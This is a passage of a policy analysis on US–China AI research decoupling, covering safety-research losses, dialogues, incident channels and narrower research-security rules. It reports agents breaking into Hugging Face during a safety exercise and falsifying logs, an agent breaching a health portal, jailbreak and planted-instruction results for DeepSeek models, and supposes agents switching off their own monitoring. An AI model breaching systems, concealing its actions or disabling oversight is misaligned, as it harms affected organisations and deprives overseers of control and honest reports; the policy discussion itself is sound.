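If both sides became more secretive, personal contacts would matter most when they were scarce. A company can stop publishing in a day, but two laboratories may need years to build enough trust to share unfinished work. Cutting collaboration therefore does relatively little harm while papers and model weights are widely available, and much more harm once they become hard to get.

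## What does AI safety research lose?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Decoupling between the United States and China probably does little harm to published safety research, because researchers in one country can learn a method from the other's papers without a joint project. The larger losses are likely in things that researchers and companies don't publish, such as warnings about accidents, tests of unreleased models and ways to check that a rival is keeping a promise. Nobody has measured these losses, and some steps in the argument for them are stronger than others.

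### Why safety work might be worth sharing

Harms from AI can cross borders. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An agent that can reach a server in Australia can also reach one in Shanghai, so China and the United States each have an interest in how well the other's companies contain their agents.

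Many AI harms affect only the country where they occur. If an American county uses a biased program to rank applications for benefits, nobody in China is harmed. The two governments also disagree about what counts as harm. China's rules on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values", while American officials treat a chatbot that repeats Chinese government positions as defective. The argument therefore applies mainly to accidents, cyberattacks, help with making weapons and loss of control.

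A safety method that prevents cross-border harm is useful wherever developers build the same kind of system. Once published, it comes close to being what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus essay that was a runner-up in a 2026 contest, argues that as American and Chinese capabilities converge, the two countries face the same technical risks and gain more from understanding them together.

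To illustrate what countries could lose by separating their AI research, suppose a reliable test of whether an AI agent will escape from its test environment is worth 10 to each of two countries.

| Invented example | Test costs 6 | Test costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country decides alone | Both develop it, for a combined gain of 8 | Neither develops it |
| They share the cost of one test | Combined gain of 14 | Combined gain of 8 |

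If the test costs 6, each country will pay for it separately, wasting 6 on duplicate work. If it costs 12, neither country will pay for it alone, so both go without. Publishing the results prevents the duplication, since one country can use what the other has paid for, but it doesn't get the more expensive test funded. Economies this large can easily afford the work behind most safety papers, so the lack of funding probably affects only expensive projects, such as a large computing cluster reserved for safety experiments.

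Published safety methods already spread between countries. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chinese developers adopted it, and in 2023 a team at Peking University published a version that scores helpfulness and harm separately. The British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. Duplicate work also has some value because it can expose errors in the original.

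A published safety method protects people abroad only if developers notice it and adopt it. American chemists tended to overlook Chinese papers unless the authors had strong American networks, and a good safety paper from Beijing could be overlooked too. Even if a company knows about a method, it may skip any check that takes time when it is in a hurry to release a model. Personal contact might persuade its engineers that the check is worthwhile, though it won't remove the commercial pressure.

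Separation could also leave the two countries with test results that nobody can compare. Suppose a model helps with a forbidden request 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. An American institute that makes each request once reports a failure rate of 5%. A Chinese institute that makes each request ten times and counts any success reports 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Both figures are correct, but an official who saw only the figures would think the institutes had tested very different models. Full descriptions of the procedures would explain the difference, but developers often leave out such details, as Hugging Face found when it tried to match DeepSeek's scores.

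Warnings depend more on direct contact, because they lose their value quickly. If engineers in Hangzhou found that their agents had learned to switch off their own monitoring, a paper might appear months later or never, but a message to engineers in California would let them check their own agents the same day. People also act faster on a warning from somebody they trust, just as trust led the Glasgow physicists to believe the Moscow sapphire measurement long before they could repeat it. But companies have commercial reasons to hide embarrassing failures even from rivals in their own city, so open borders alone would not produce many such messages.

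### How much safety research is joint

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses data from the Emerging Technology Observatory to show where the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers worked. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and was still the largest in 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

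If every joint paper with China disappeared, most American safety research would therefore continue much as before. The effect on Chinese safety research could be larger, but these figures count only papers with American authors, so they don't show what share of China's safety papers have American co-authors. When Chinese scientists lost American co-authors after 2018, their output of top papers fell by several times more than those co-authors' share of the work would explain, and something similar could happen in AI safety.

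China is the largest US partner in AI safety research partly because it produces so much research. Across AI as a whole, Gallo and colleagues found fewer joint US–China papers than the two countries' output alone would predict, but Bucknall and colleagues did not adjust their safety figures for output. They also counted a paper with American, Chinese and British authors once for China and once for Britain.

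The figures stop just as ChatGPT brought many new people and much more money into the field, so they don't show whether joint safety work has since grown or shrunk. They also leave out most of what companies do internally. The grant conditions that NSF announced in 2026 would also apply to safety researchers, which could further reduce the number of joint papers.

### Which work rivals could share

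Governments have reason to be wary of sharing safety work because some of it makes AI systems more capable. RLHF made language models less likely to produce harmful answers, but also much better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Bucknall and colleagues examined this risk and three others. Joint work could help a rival more than the country in the lead. It could reveal sensitive information unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

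They applied these four criteria to four areas in which people had proposed or begun international cooperation. One was verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system or its hardware. Another was protocols, which are agreed procedures such as rules for reporting accidents. The other two were infrastructure, which includes shared computers and software, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

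| Risk, as judged by Bucknall and colleagues | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI capabilities worldwide | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Advances the rival's capabilities in particular | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposes other sensitive information | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate |
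| Gives opportunities for harm | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification and protocols suit rivals best. Verification is relatively safe because the inspector only confirms what the other side has already declared. For example, an inspector would check a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, rather than investigate what data the model learned from. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

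Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its security works. A country that helps to write the checking software could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Joint development also makes a government more likely to trust the software, because its own engineers helped to build it.

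Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on how to define an AI incident, or how to store a model's weights securely, without describing their own defences. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese organisations have used the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to push standards that favour Chinese companies, but regard such misuse as the exception.

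Evaluations are harder to share because testing a model's limits means getting its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, but it also improved performance on many tasks so much that some developers built it into their products. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also reveal which steps are difficult, and it gives a malicious developer a score to improve. Tests for false or biased statements have neither problem.

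Sharing computing infrastructure is risky because a cluster built for safety experiments can train a harmful model just as well. But sharing the cluster would make such misuse easier for the other side to detect.

These verdicts are informed judgements rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the table shows where cooperation is least dangerous, which may not be where it is most useful. Protocols are low-risk partly because nobody learns much new from them. Evaluations are riskier, but a better test for dangerous behaviour could matter far more than a common definition. Bucknall and colleagues say their findings are no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

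In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. A Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Some AI safety measures, such as software that monitors an agent from outside, could similarly be shared without revealing how the model works. RLHF is different because it changes the model itself, so a developer can't share how it makes a model safer without also sharing how it makes the product better.

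### Reports and dialogues

American and Chinese researchers still meet to discuss AI safety, even though their governments moved apart on the subject in 2025. In February, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. In June, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). China Focus describes unofficial channels that continued throughout.

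The oldest of these dialogues, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds. Its main product is a glossary, first published in August 2024, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. A glossary is a modest result for five years of talks, but it could keep negotiators from signing an agreement without realizing that they define a term like "autonomous" differently.

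The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent computer scientists from China and the West, held five sessions between October 2023 and early 2026. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Venice, participants proposed research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues later judged one of the safer areas for cooperation. The Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. The participants have no power to enforce the red lines, but some advise their governments.

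The Singapore Consensus of mid-2025 set out shared research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It grew out of a conference hosted by Singapore's government and had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China.

The International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research on the risks of advanced AI. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. The report gives American and Chinese officials a common summary of the evidence to use when they argue about what to do. But because it reviews existing research, it depends on what laboratories choose to publish, and its writers can read a paper from Hangzhou whether or not the researchers had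 American partners.

China Focus argues that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. Its evidence is a list of meetings, statements and new organisations, which shows activity but not how much joint research resulted. Almost none of what the cooperation produced is experimental work. The two sides have agreed on which problems matter, but they still work on solving them mostly in separate laboratories.

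The essay is more convincing on why these channels lasted. Private foundations paid for several of them, so no government could end them by cutting a budget. US–China cooperation on climate change, by contrast, relied on support from top leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The drawback of private funding is that the people who attend the AI dialogues work largely apart from those who advise Congress on competition with China, and there is no process for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into official American standards.

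Government ties tend to complicate Chinese participants' work with foreign colleagues. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, a loose coalition launched in February 2025, includes agencies with direct government ties. Its members may find it easier to influence policy, but foreign colleagues can't always tell whether a member is giving a scientific opinion or an official one. That doubt limits which joint projects are feasible, and would do so even if Washington lifted all its restrictions.

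### Testing a model without its maker

Government institutes have gone further than the dialogues by testing models together, but so far mainly among friendly countries. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. That November, the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes (which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025) ran a pilot test using British and Singaporean software. China was not a founding member of the network and took no part in the pilot.

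The US government can still examine Chinese models whose weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

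CAISI learned this without DeepSeek's help. Because CAISI is a government body that promotes American AI, a sceptical reader might doubt its choice of tests, but anyone can download the same weights and check. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which a Chinese institute would be unlikely to count as a safety failure. Two countries could therefore agree on every jailbreak result for a model and still disagree about whether it was safe.

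Tests of this kind show how a model behaves but often not why. DeepSeek's engineers may have tried to train the model to refuse malicious requests and failed, or they may have put little effort into it. The training records would show which is true, and the remedy depends on the answer. An outside institute also can't see what dangers the company looked for before release, what its staff noticed but didn't disclose, or what its next model can do.

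The most serious limitation of testing open weights is that an institute gets them when everyone else does, and by then nobody can recall them. The American and British testers of o1, by contrast, could report a problem while OpenAI still had time to fix it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a company's internal exercise, so no foreign institute that examined only released models could have foreseen the problem.

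Ending restrictions on university research would not give CAISI access to DeepSeek's unreleased models. The company would have to agree, and the Chinese government would probably object, just as the US government would object if OpenAI showed its next model to a Chinese agency. Secure testing environments might eventually help by letting a tester run confidential questions on a confidential model without either side seeing the other's secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that protect the test questions, but rivals would need much more than that before relying on such a system. For now, decoupling mainly deprives governments of the chance to compare testing methods, since neither would have let the other test its country's best models anyway.

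Chinese evaluators are worse off in one respect, because they can't test the closed American models as freely as CAISI tested DeepSeek's.

### The official US–China channel

The two governments have begun to discuss some of this directly. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). This was the first under the trade mechanism, but officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each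 other about AI incidents.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It named He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as the leaders of the September talks. Three days before that date in November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place.

Bessent's stated aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The alerts fall under protocols, the area Bucknall and colleagues judged least risky. Sharing test methods is more delicate because some tests could teach the other side how to get more out of its models, so officials would have to decide which ones they could discuss.

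An incident channel needs a lot of preparation before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to share, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on incidents that seriously hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. The threshold would have to be high enough to keep routine faults from burying important warnings, but not so high that the first message might arrive after the hospital had closed.

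When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

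Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They also haven't said what counts as a major military action or how much a human must do to count as involved. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in some sense, but may do little more than press a button.

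Research on verification could help countries check some promises but not others. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and their results helped to advance agreements on limiting such tests. This was possible because an underground explosion shakes the ground in ways that instruments can measure. Compliance with a rule requiring human approval leaves no such trace, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left. The amount of computing power used to train a model is easier to check, because training requires large buildings full of specialised chips, though Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for checking it as still in their infancy.

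Critics also suspect that China uses talks to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that Beijing's goal was to keep talking and drag things out. He was speaking about the year's summits in general, so this is weak evidence about the AI dialogue. The prospect of talks also did not stop the US Commerce Department from issuing new rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the dispute over chips could instead spoil the discussion of safety.

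Each side will use the talks to learn about the other. China Focus presents this as a benefit and urges Washington to treat the unofficial dialogues as a source of intelligence rather than a concession. Chinese officials can reason the same way, so the exchange favours whichever side listens better and reveals less. A government worried about this can send experts who don't know its secrets, though they will be better able to discuss definitions than a recent failure.

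Incident reports are the hardest case, because a useful warning may reveal what a country's systems can do and where they are weak. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. A short message could list the addresses under attack, when the attack began and how to block it, without describing the model responsible. That would be enough for a hospital to defend itself, but researchers trying to prevent the next incident would learn very little from it.

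## What does security gain, and could narrower limits achieve it?

Restrictions have ended many contacts between American researchers and Chinese institutions with military links, but it is unknown whether they have slowed China's military or surveillance use of AI. The published evidence mostly documents contact, and the few detailed cases of possible transfer concern missiles, explosives and materials. Those cases still help show which kinds of contact are riskiest and whether rules narrower than a general ban could address them.

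### The congressional evidence

The most detailed case for restriction is *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report that Republicans on the House Select Committee on the CCP released in September 2025. Investigators found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged support from the Department of Defense and involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. Just over half had partners in what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

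That category is broad. It covers the armed forces' laboratories, the state arms companies, the "Seven Sons of National Defence" (a group of universities with close military ties), and every university that China's defence-science agency helps to run. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also teaches medicine and law, is in the last group. A paper in the count may therefore come from a missile designer or from a department that does no military work. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* describes about 800 of the papers as direct collaboration with "Chinese military entities", a stronger claim than the committee first made. Accounts of the money also differ. The committee's report links the papers to over 300 grants, while *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), an Associated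 Press story in The Independent, puts the figure at about 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion.

The committee described about 20 cases in detail. It picked them to illustrate the danger, so they show what can happen but not how often. One is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. The US Navy, the US Army and NASA funded it, and its authors included researchers at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. The Navy's grant was for planning missions for swarms of autonomous machines that may come under attack. The committee is right that such methods have military uses, but most reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics, and Beihang's engineers could have read the published paper anyway. To show a transfer of capability, the committee would need evidence that Beihang learned something from the collaboration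 that was not in the paper.

In another case, the Navy funded a paper on distributed learning by researchers at Rutgers University and Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a corporate laboratory that has also worked on facial recognition and on matching people across surveillance cameras. The committee does not trace any surveillance system to the joint paper. It objects partly on the ethical ground that American public money should not pay for work with an organisation that helps a government monitor its citizens. One can hold that view even if the paper was harmless, and estimates of lost research output cannot refute it.

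The committee's best evidence of actual transfer comes from outside AI. A professor at Duke University ran a joint laboratory on high-speed flight with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. Two of his Chinese partners, both former students of his, also worked on defence projects in China. A scientist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington did Pentagon-funded research while leading a team at a Chinese state institute, and Chinese news articles linked that team's work on nitrogen to a new generation of nuclear weapons. The third case rests on a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It says that an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology helped China develop materials for advanced weapons.

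The document is the most persuasive of these because a Chinese government body appears to be claiming the benefit itself, although officials often exaggerate what a partnership has achieved. News articles are a poor guide to weapons design. None of the three accounts includes an estimate of how much longer China would have needed without American help. But all three involved years of close work through a joint laboratory, a second appointment or a long partnership, which is how tacit knowledge usually passes. They are much better evidence for limiting second appointments and joint laboratories than for banning co-authored papers.

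The committee also cites Chinese government directives that encourage scholars abroad to use foreign laboratories and funding to develop technology for China. It adds that the openness is not mutual, because China restricts foreign access to its largest database of academic papers. The directives are good evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

### Fewer contacts or less capability

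Universities dispute parts of this account. In 2024 the committee counted about 8,800 joint papers and accused three joint institutes in China of passing on American technology. Tang (2024), in *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*, reported that Georgia Tech called the claims about its Shenzhen institute unsubstantiated and said no research took place there. Berkeley said its own staff did only openly published research, but that it had no oversight of research done at its institute only by non-Berkeley employees, which partly supports the committee. Both universities were withdrawing from their institutes.

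The main university associations made a broader argument against the SAFE Research Act, a bill the committee's chairman attached to *Fox in the Henhouse* and Congress left out of the 2026 defence act. AAU and APLU (2025) warned that its definitions would cover almost any agreement with a Chinese university in the previous five years, including study-abroad and language programmes. They also argued that joint work shows Americans where China is ahead, so ending it would leave the United States more exposed to surprise. They quoted guidance from August 2025 in which the Pentagon's research officials judged that the benefits of open research greatly outweigh any security gained by controlling fundamental research. Universities have money at stake, but those officials had no obvious reason to play down a threat to the armed forces.

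The department has since become stricter. In August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to the department's October announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described these as the termination of more than 80 collaborations, which is a slightly different claim.

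Some of the ties had little to do with military research. Virginia Tech sped up its planned closure of a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). The university also told the Pentagon that its active work with Shandong University had stopped in 2019 and that the recent joint papers came from that earlier work. An investigator counting papers would have mistaken this for an active collaboration. The University of North Carolina ended a study-abroad programme with Fudan University, according to *Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*, an article from the conservative advocacy group AMAC.

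The same article describes a US Air Force institute's study of the foreign contacts of 98 Chinese military laboratories. These contacts ranged from conference lectures to joint product development, and some involved military applications of AI. Because the contacts varied so much, their number is a poor measure of how much know-how they transferred.

ASPI cites the fall in joint work as evidence that research-security policies are having an effect. The fall shows at most that the policies achieved their immediate aim of reducing collaboration, not that they slowed Chinese research. ASPI itself warns that democracies could lose touch with new centres of innovation and, as a result, lose influence over how technology develops.

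### Losing less than the rival

A restriction that harms American research may still make sense if it harms Chinese research more. A country makes an absolute gain when its own position improves, and a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's. It can therefore make a relative gain while becoming worse off. In this invented example, the numbers stand for useful research output.

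| Invented example | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open collaboration | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After A's restriction | 97 | 80 | 17 |
| Change | −3 | −10 | +7 |

Whether A should be pleased depends on how much it minds B's progress. Let w be the weight that A gives to B's output, from 0 (A does not care) to 1 (a gain for B is as bad as an equal loss for A):

A's net benefit = change in A's output − w × change in B's output

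Here the net benefit is −3 + 10w, so the restriction is worthwhile if w is above 0.3. For missile guidance, most American officials would put w close to 1. For cancer treatment, w should be 0 or negative, because American patients benefit from Chinese discoveries. A single rule for all research would apply equally to both.

The result can also change over time. If B finds new partners and its loss shrinks from 10 to 2 while A still loses 3, the restriction is a mistake at any weight up to 1. Visa limits can even lower A's output and raise B's by keeping strong students in B.

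Both sides can cite the findings of Aghion and colleagues. Supporters of restriction can point out that Chinese researchers published fewer papers in top journals, and that China has the larger share of the joint output at risk. Opponents can reply that the Chinese researchers lost only 6% of their citations, while American life scientists with Chinese links lost about 10% in the study by Jia and colleagues. The two studies cover different fields and chose their researchers differently, so the difference between the percentages doesn't show who gained. Filling in the table for real countries would require measuring both losses in the same field.

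These studies also count many medicine and chemistry papers that have no bearing on security. An official who wants to hold back Chinese science in general could call the result a success, but it provides very little evidence about whether China's military AI has slowed, because neither study measured military capability.

The reasoning changes when a rival's improvement protects both countries. Suppose a serious AI accident in Country B would cause each country a loss of 100, and B has a 4% chance of causing one this year. A knows a monitoring method that would halve that chance. Sharing it reduces each country's expected loss from 4 to 2. If A subtracts B's gain, weighted by w, from its own, its net benefit is 2 − 2w, so sharing is worthwhile whenever w is below 1.

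The case for sharing a method of preventing AI accidents depends on how much of the harm would cross the border. If an accident would do 100 units of harm to country B but only 10 to country A, and sharing A's method would make it two percentage points less likely, A would gain 0.2 from sharing and B would gain 2. A's government would then keep the method to itself if it counted each unit of B's gain as a loss of more than 0.1 to A. The case for sharing is therefore strong for escaped AI agents and much weaker for a fault that would only damage a Chinese factory.

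### Five narrower rules

The *Fox in the Henhouse* investigators told the Associated Press that they wanted to end academic ties with China's military and defence industry, but not all academic ties with China. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to separate those ties from the rest. Governments can combine the following rules, as Canada's scheme does with its lists of institutions and subjects.

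| Rule | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of institutions | Work with named universities, laboratories and companies | Unlisted or renamed laboratories | Little for universities; the government needs analysts who read Chinese |
| Limits by subject | Work on named sensitive topics | General methods that also have military uses | Experts to draw the boundaries and redraw them each year |
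| Disclosure | Nothing directly, but it exposes second jobs and foreign money | People who lie, and declared work that still passes on know-how | Paperwork for every researcher, and staff to read it |
| Case-by-case review | Projects that reviewers judge dangerous | Risks that appear after approval | The most: skilled reviewers, and delay for applicants |
| Exemption for basic or safety research | Nothing; it limits the reach of the other rules | Know-how that passes through exempt projects | Little if the definition is clear, otherwise many disputes |

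Lists of organisations are popular because an administrator can check a name in minutes, but keeping them up to date is harder. Investigators for the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in 2025 that the Pentagon's list named only six of China's defence-designated laboratories, although an Air Force institute had identified dozens. They also found that such laboratories often drop the words "national defence" from their English names, as one at Xidian University did on its sign. By July 2026 the Pentagon's list had grown to 130 organisations, mostly Chinese.

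A longer list can also exclude too many researchers. Naming a whole university because it has one weapons laboratory excludes its linguists and doctors. Naming only the laboratory would be fairer but easier to evade, since researchers can often give a different department's address on their papers. ASPI's public tracker of Chinese universities offers a compromise by assigning each institution a risk level.

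Limits by subject avoid penalizing researchers in low-risk fields such as linguistics. New Zealand took a mild version of this approach in 2023, when it renewed its science agreement with China and dropped nanotechnology and superconductors from the priority subjects. The Quincy Institute proposes three tiers. Red subjects, such as hypersonic flight and advanced cryptography, would be off limits, amber subjects would need safeguards, and green subjects, such as earthquake science, would normally be open.

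AI research is difficult to sort by subject. The Quincy Institute would make research on AI ethics green, general optimisation algorithms amber and targeting software red. The green and red cases are easy to classify, but most machine-learning research concerns general methods. A program that lets a warehouse robot recognise a box may also help a drone recognise a vehicle, and its developers may not know who will use it or for what. A careful official would mark most of the field amber, so a limit by subject would soon turn into a review of each project.

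Disclosure rules fit the known abuses better than most alternatives. The committee's latest report supports a bill that would impose a government-wide ban on federally funded work with listed institutions. Yet its evidence, as described in Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*, consists largely of cases in which researchers hid foreign posts, payments or membership of recruitment programmes. They broke existing rules. Stricter checks on second jobs would address that conduct directly, whereas a ban on listed partners would mostly affect people who declared everything.

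Universities accept some tightening of this kind. In RealClearEducation's *America Must Continue Leading the World in Science* (2026), the Association of American Universities (AAU) called it reasonable for a bill to lower the threshold for reporting foreign funding from $250,000 to $50,000 for most countries and to zero for China. But it opposed the bill's ban on contracts with Chinese entities without a waiver from the education secretary, because it expected waivers to be very rare.

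### Review, and what it would have to catch

Case-by-case review can weigh the partner, the subject and the kind of contact together. The Pentagon has done this since 2023 with a table of risk factors for its grant officers. At first the table prohibited only active membership of a foreign recruitment programme that the law defines as malign. It listed work with military institutions as something to discourage or make safer.

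The committee found serious weaknesses in the Pentagon's reviews. Different offices used different tools, did not share their assessments of the same applicant and sometimes could not open their own grant records. Officials aimed to check only about 20% of awards after making them. The committee took these weaknesses as a reason for outright bans, but they are just as much a reason to repair the reviews. In December 2025 the Pentagon ordered some repairs, including a shared store of risk assessments and, where practicable, automated vetting, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI*. Keeping skilled staff remains a harder problem. AAU and APLU pointed out that the agencies were losing many of the people who handled research security.

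To compare reviews with a ban, suppose Americans propose 1,000 joint AI projects with China, ten of which would give China something of military value. Suppose also that reviewers catch eight of those ten but wrongly block 99 of the 990 harmless projects.

| Invented example | Dangerous projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 |
| Complete ban | 10 of 10 | 990 of 990 |

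The ban stops two more dangerous projects than the reviews do, but it also stops 891 more harmless ones. Ignoring the cost of the reviews, the ban is the better policy only if one transfer does more harm than about 450 ordinary projects do good. If the reviewers are poor and catch only two of the ten dangerous projects, that figure falls to about 110. Nobody knows the real numbers. A government will prefer the ban on almost any figures if it believes a single transfer could decide a war, but not if it thinks most transfers save the rival a few months.

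### Exempting basic and safety research

The existing exemption for fundamental research covers most academic AI, and advocates of restriction attack it for that reason. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that calling research fundamental does not make it harmless and may even make it easier to exploit. It also objects that scientists often decide whether their own work qualifies, and that wanting to publish gives them an incentive to say yes.

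Defenders of the exemption may answer that the Chinese armed forces can read a published paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. Restricting the collaboration withholds only what the partners would have told each other in person. The Duke and Carnegie cases suggest that this can be valuable. Even so, open publication reduces the likely security gain from a ban on ordinary co-authorship, particularly in AI, where so many papers come with code. An intermediate rule could leave joint papers exempt and require approval for joint laboratories, second appointments and long visits.

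A rule based only on who the partner is treats a joint project to keep AI agents from escaping their test environment the same as one on drone targeting. An exemption for AI safety research would allow the first project, but it should not cover everything that researchers call "safety", since methods such as RLHF also make models more useful. The government could instead exempt specific activities. Setting common definitions of an AI incident and developing software to check a declared use of computer chips are good candidates, because Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols and verification the least risky areas for cooperation between rivals. Tests of whether a model can help to build a weapon would still need review.

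Such an exemption would have little downside, because few safety papers have authors in both countries. Its benefits would also be limited, because it could protect university projects but could not make companies disclose accidents.

### The 2024 agreement and "smart openness"

The United States and China already have a framework for joint science, the Science and Technology Agreement, which they first signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024. It formally covers only cooperation between the two governments, so it neither allows nor forbids a professor to write a paper with a colleague in Nanjing. The Quincy Institute has set out the main changes:

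- Each side must give the other's researchers access to facilities and data in proportion to what its own researchers receive.
- The partners must share complete and timely data from joint projects.
- The two governments must set up a binding way to settle disputes, including those over intellectual property.
- The agencies that run joint projects must review their scope and the data that come out of them.

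This interpretation draws partly on one author's understanding of what the negotiators wanted, and the institute only presumes that the reviews will cover security. The renewal also narrowed the agreement. ASPI reports that the renewal removed provisions that had encouraged ties between institutions outside government. The US State Department said at the time that the agreement covered only basic research and did not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

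The Quincy Institute wants universities to adopt similar principles, which it calls "smart openness". Suppose a team in Michigan wants to work with Tsinghua University on reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles, which would probably be an amber subject. Before starting, the team would enter its members, funders, data plan and ownership terms in a secure national register. A panel of experts would examine the entry, and the team would need a registration number to draw its grant money. The partners would work in a monitored cloud system and record what access each side gave the other. Before publication, an independent reviewer would have about 14 days to flag sensitive details. Every year, security agencies, science agencies and universities would decide together whether to tighten or relax the rules for each subject.

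The plan would appeal to researchers because it would give them a clear answer before they begin work. It would also catch much of what the committee complains about, including undeclared appointments. Its costs would fall most heavily on smaller universities, which would have to hire specialists in export controls and data protection. Reciprocity would be hard to measure in AI because there is no agreed way to compare the value of a Chinese dataset with that of an hour on an American computing cluster.

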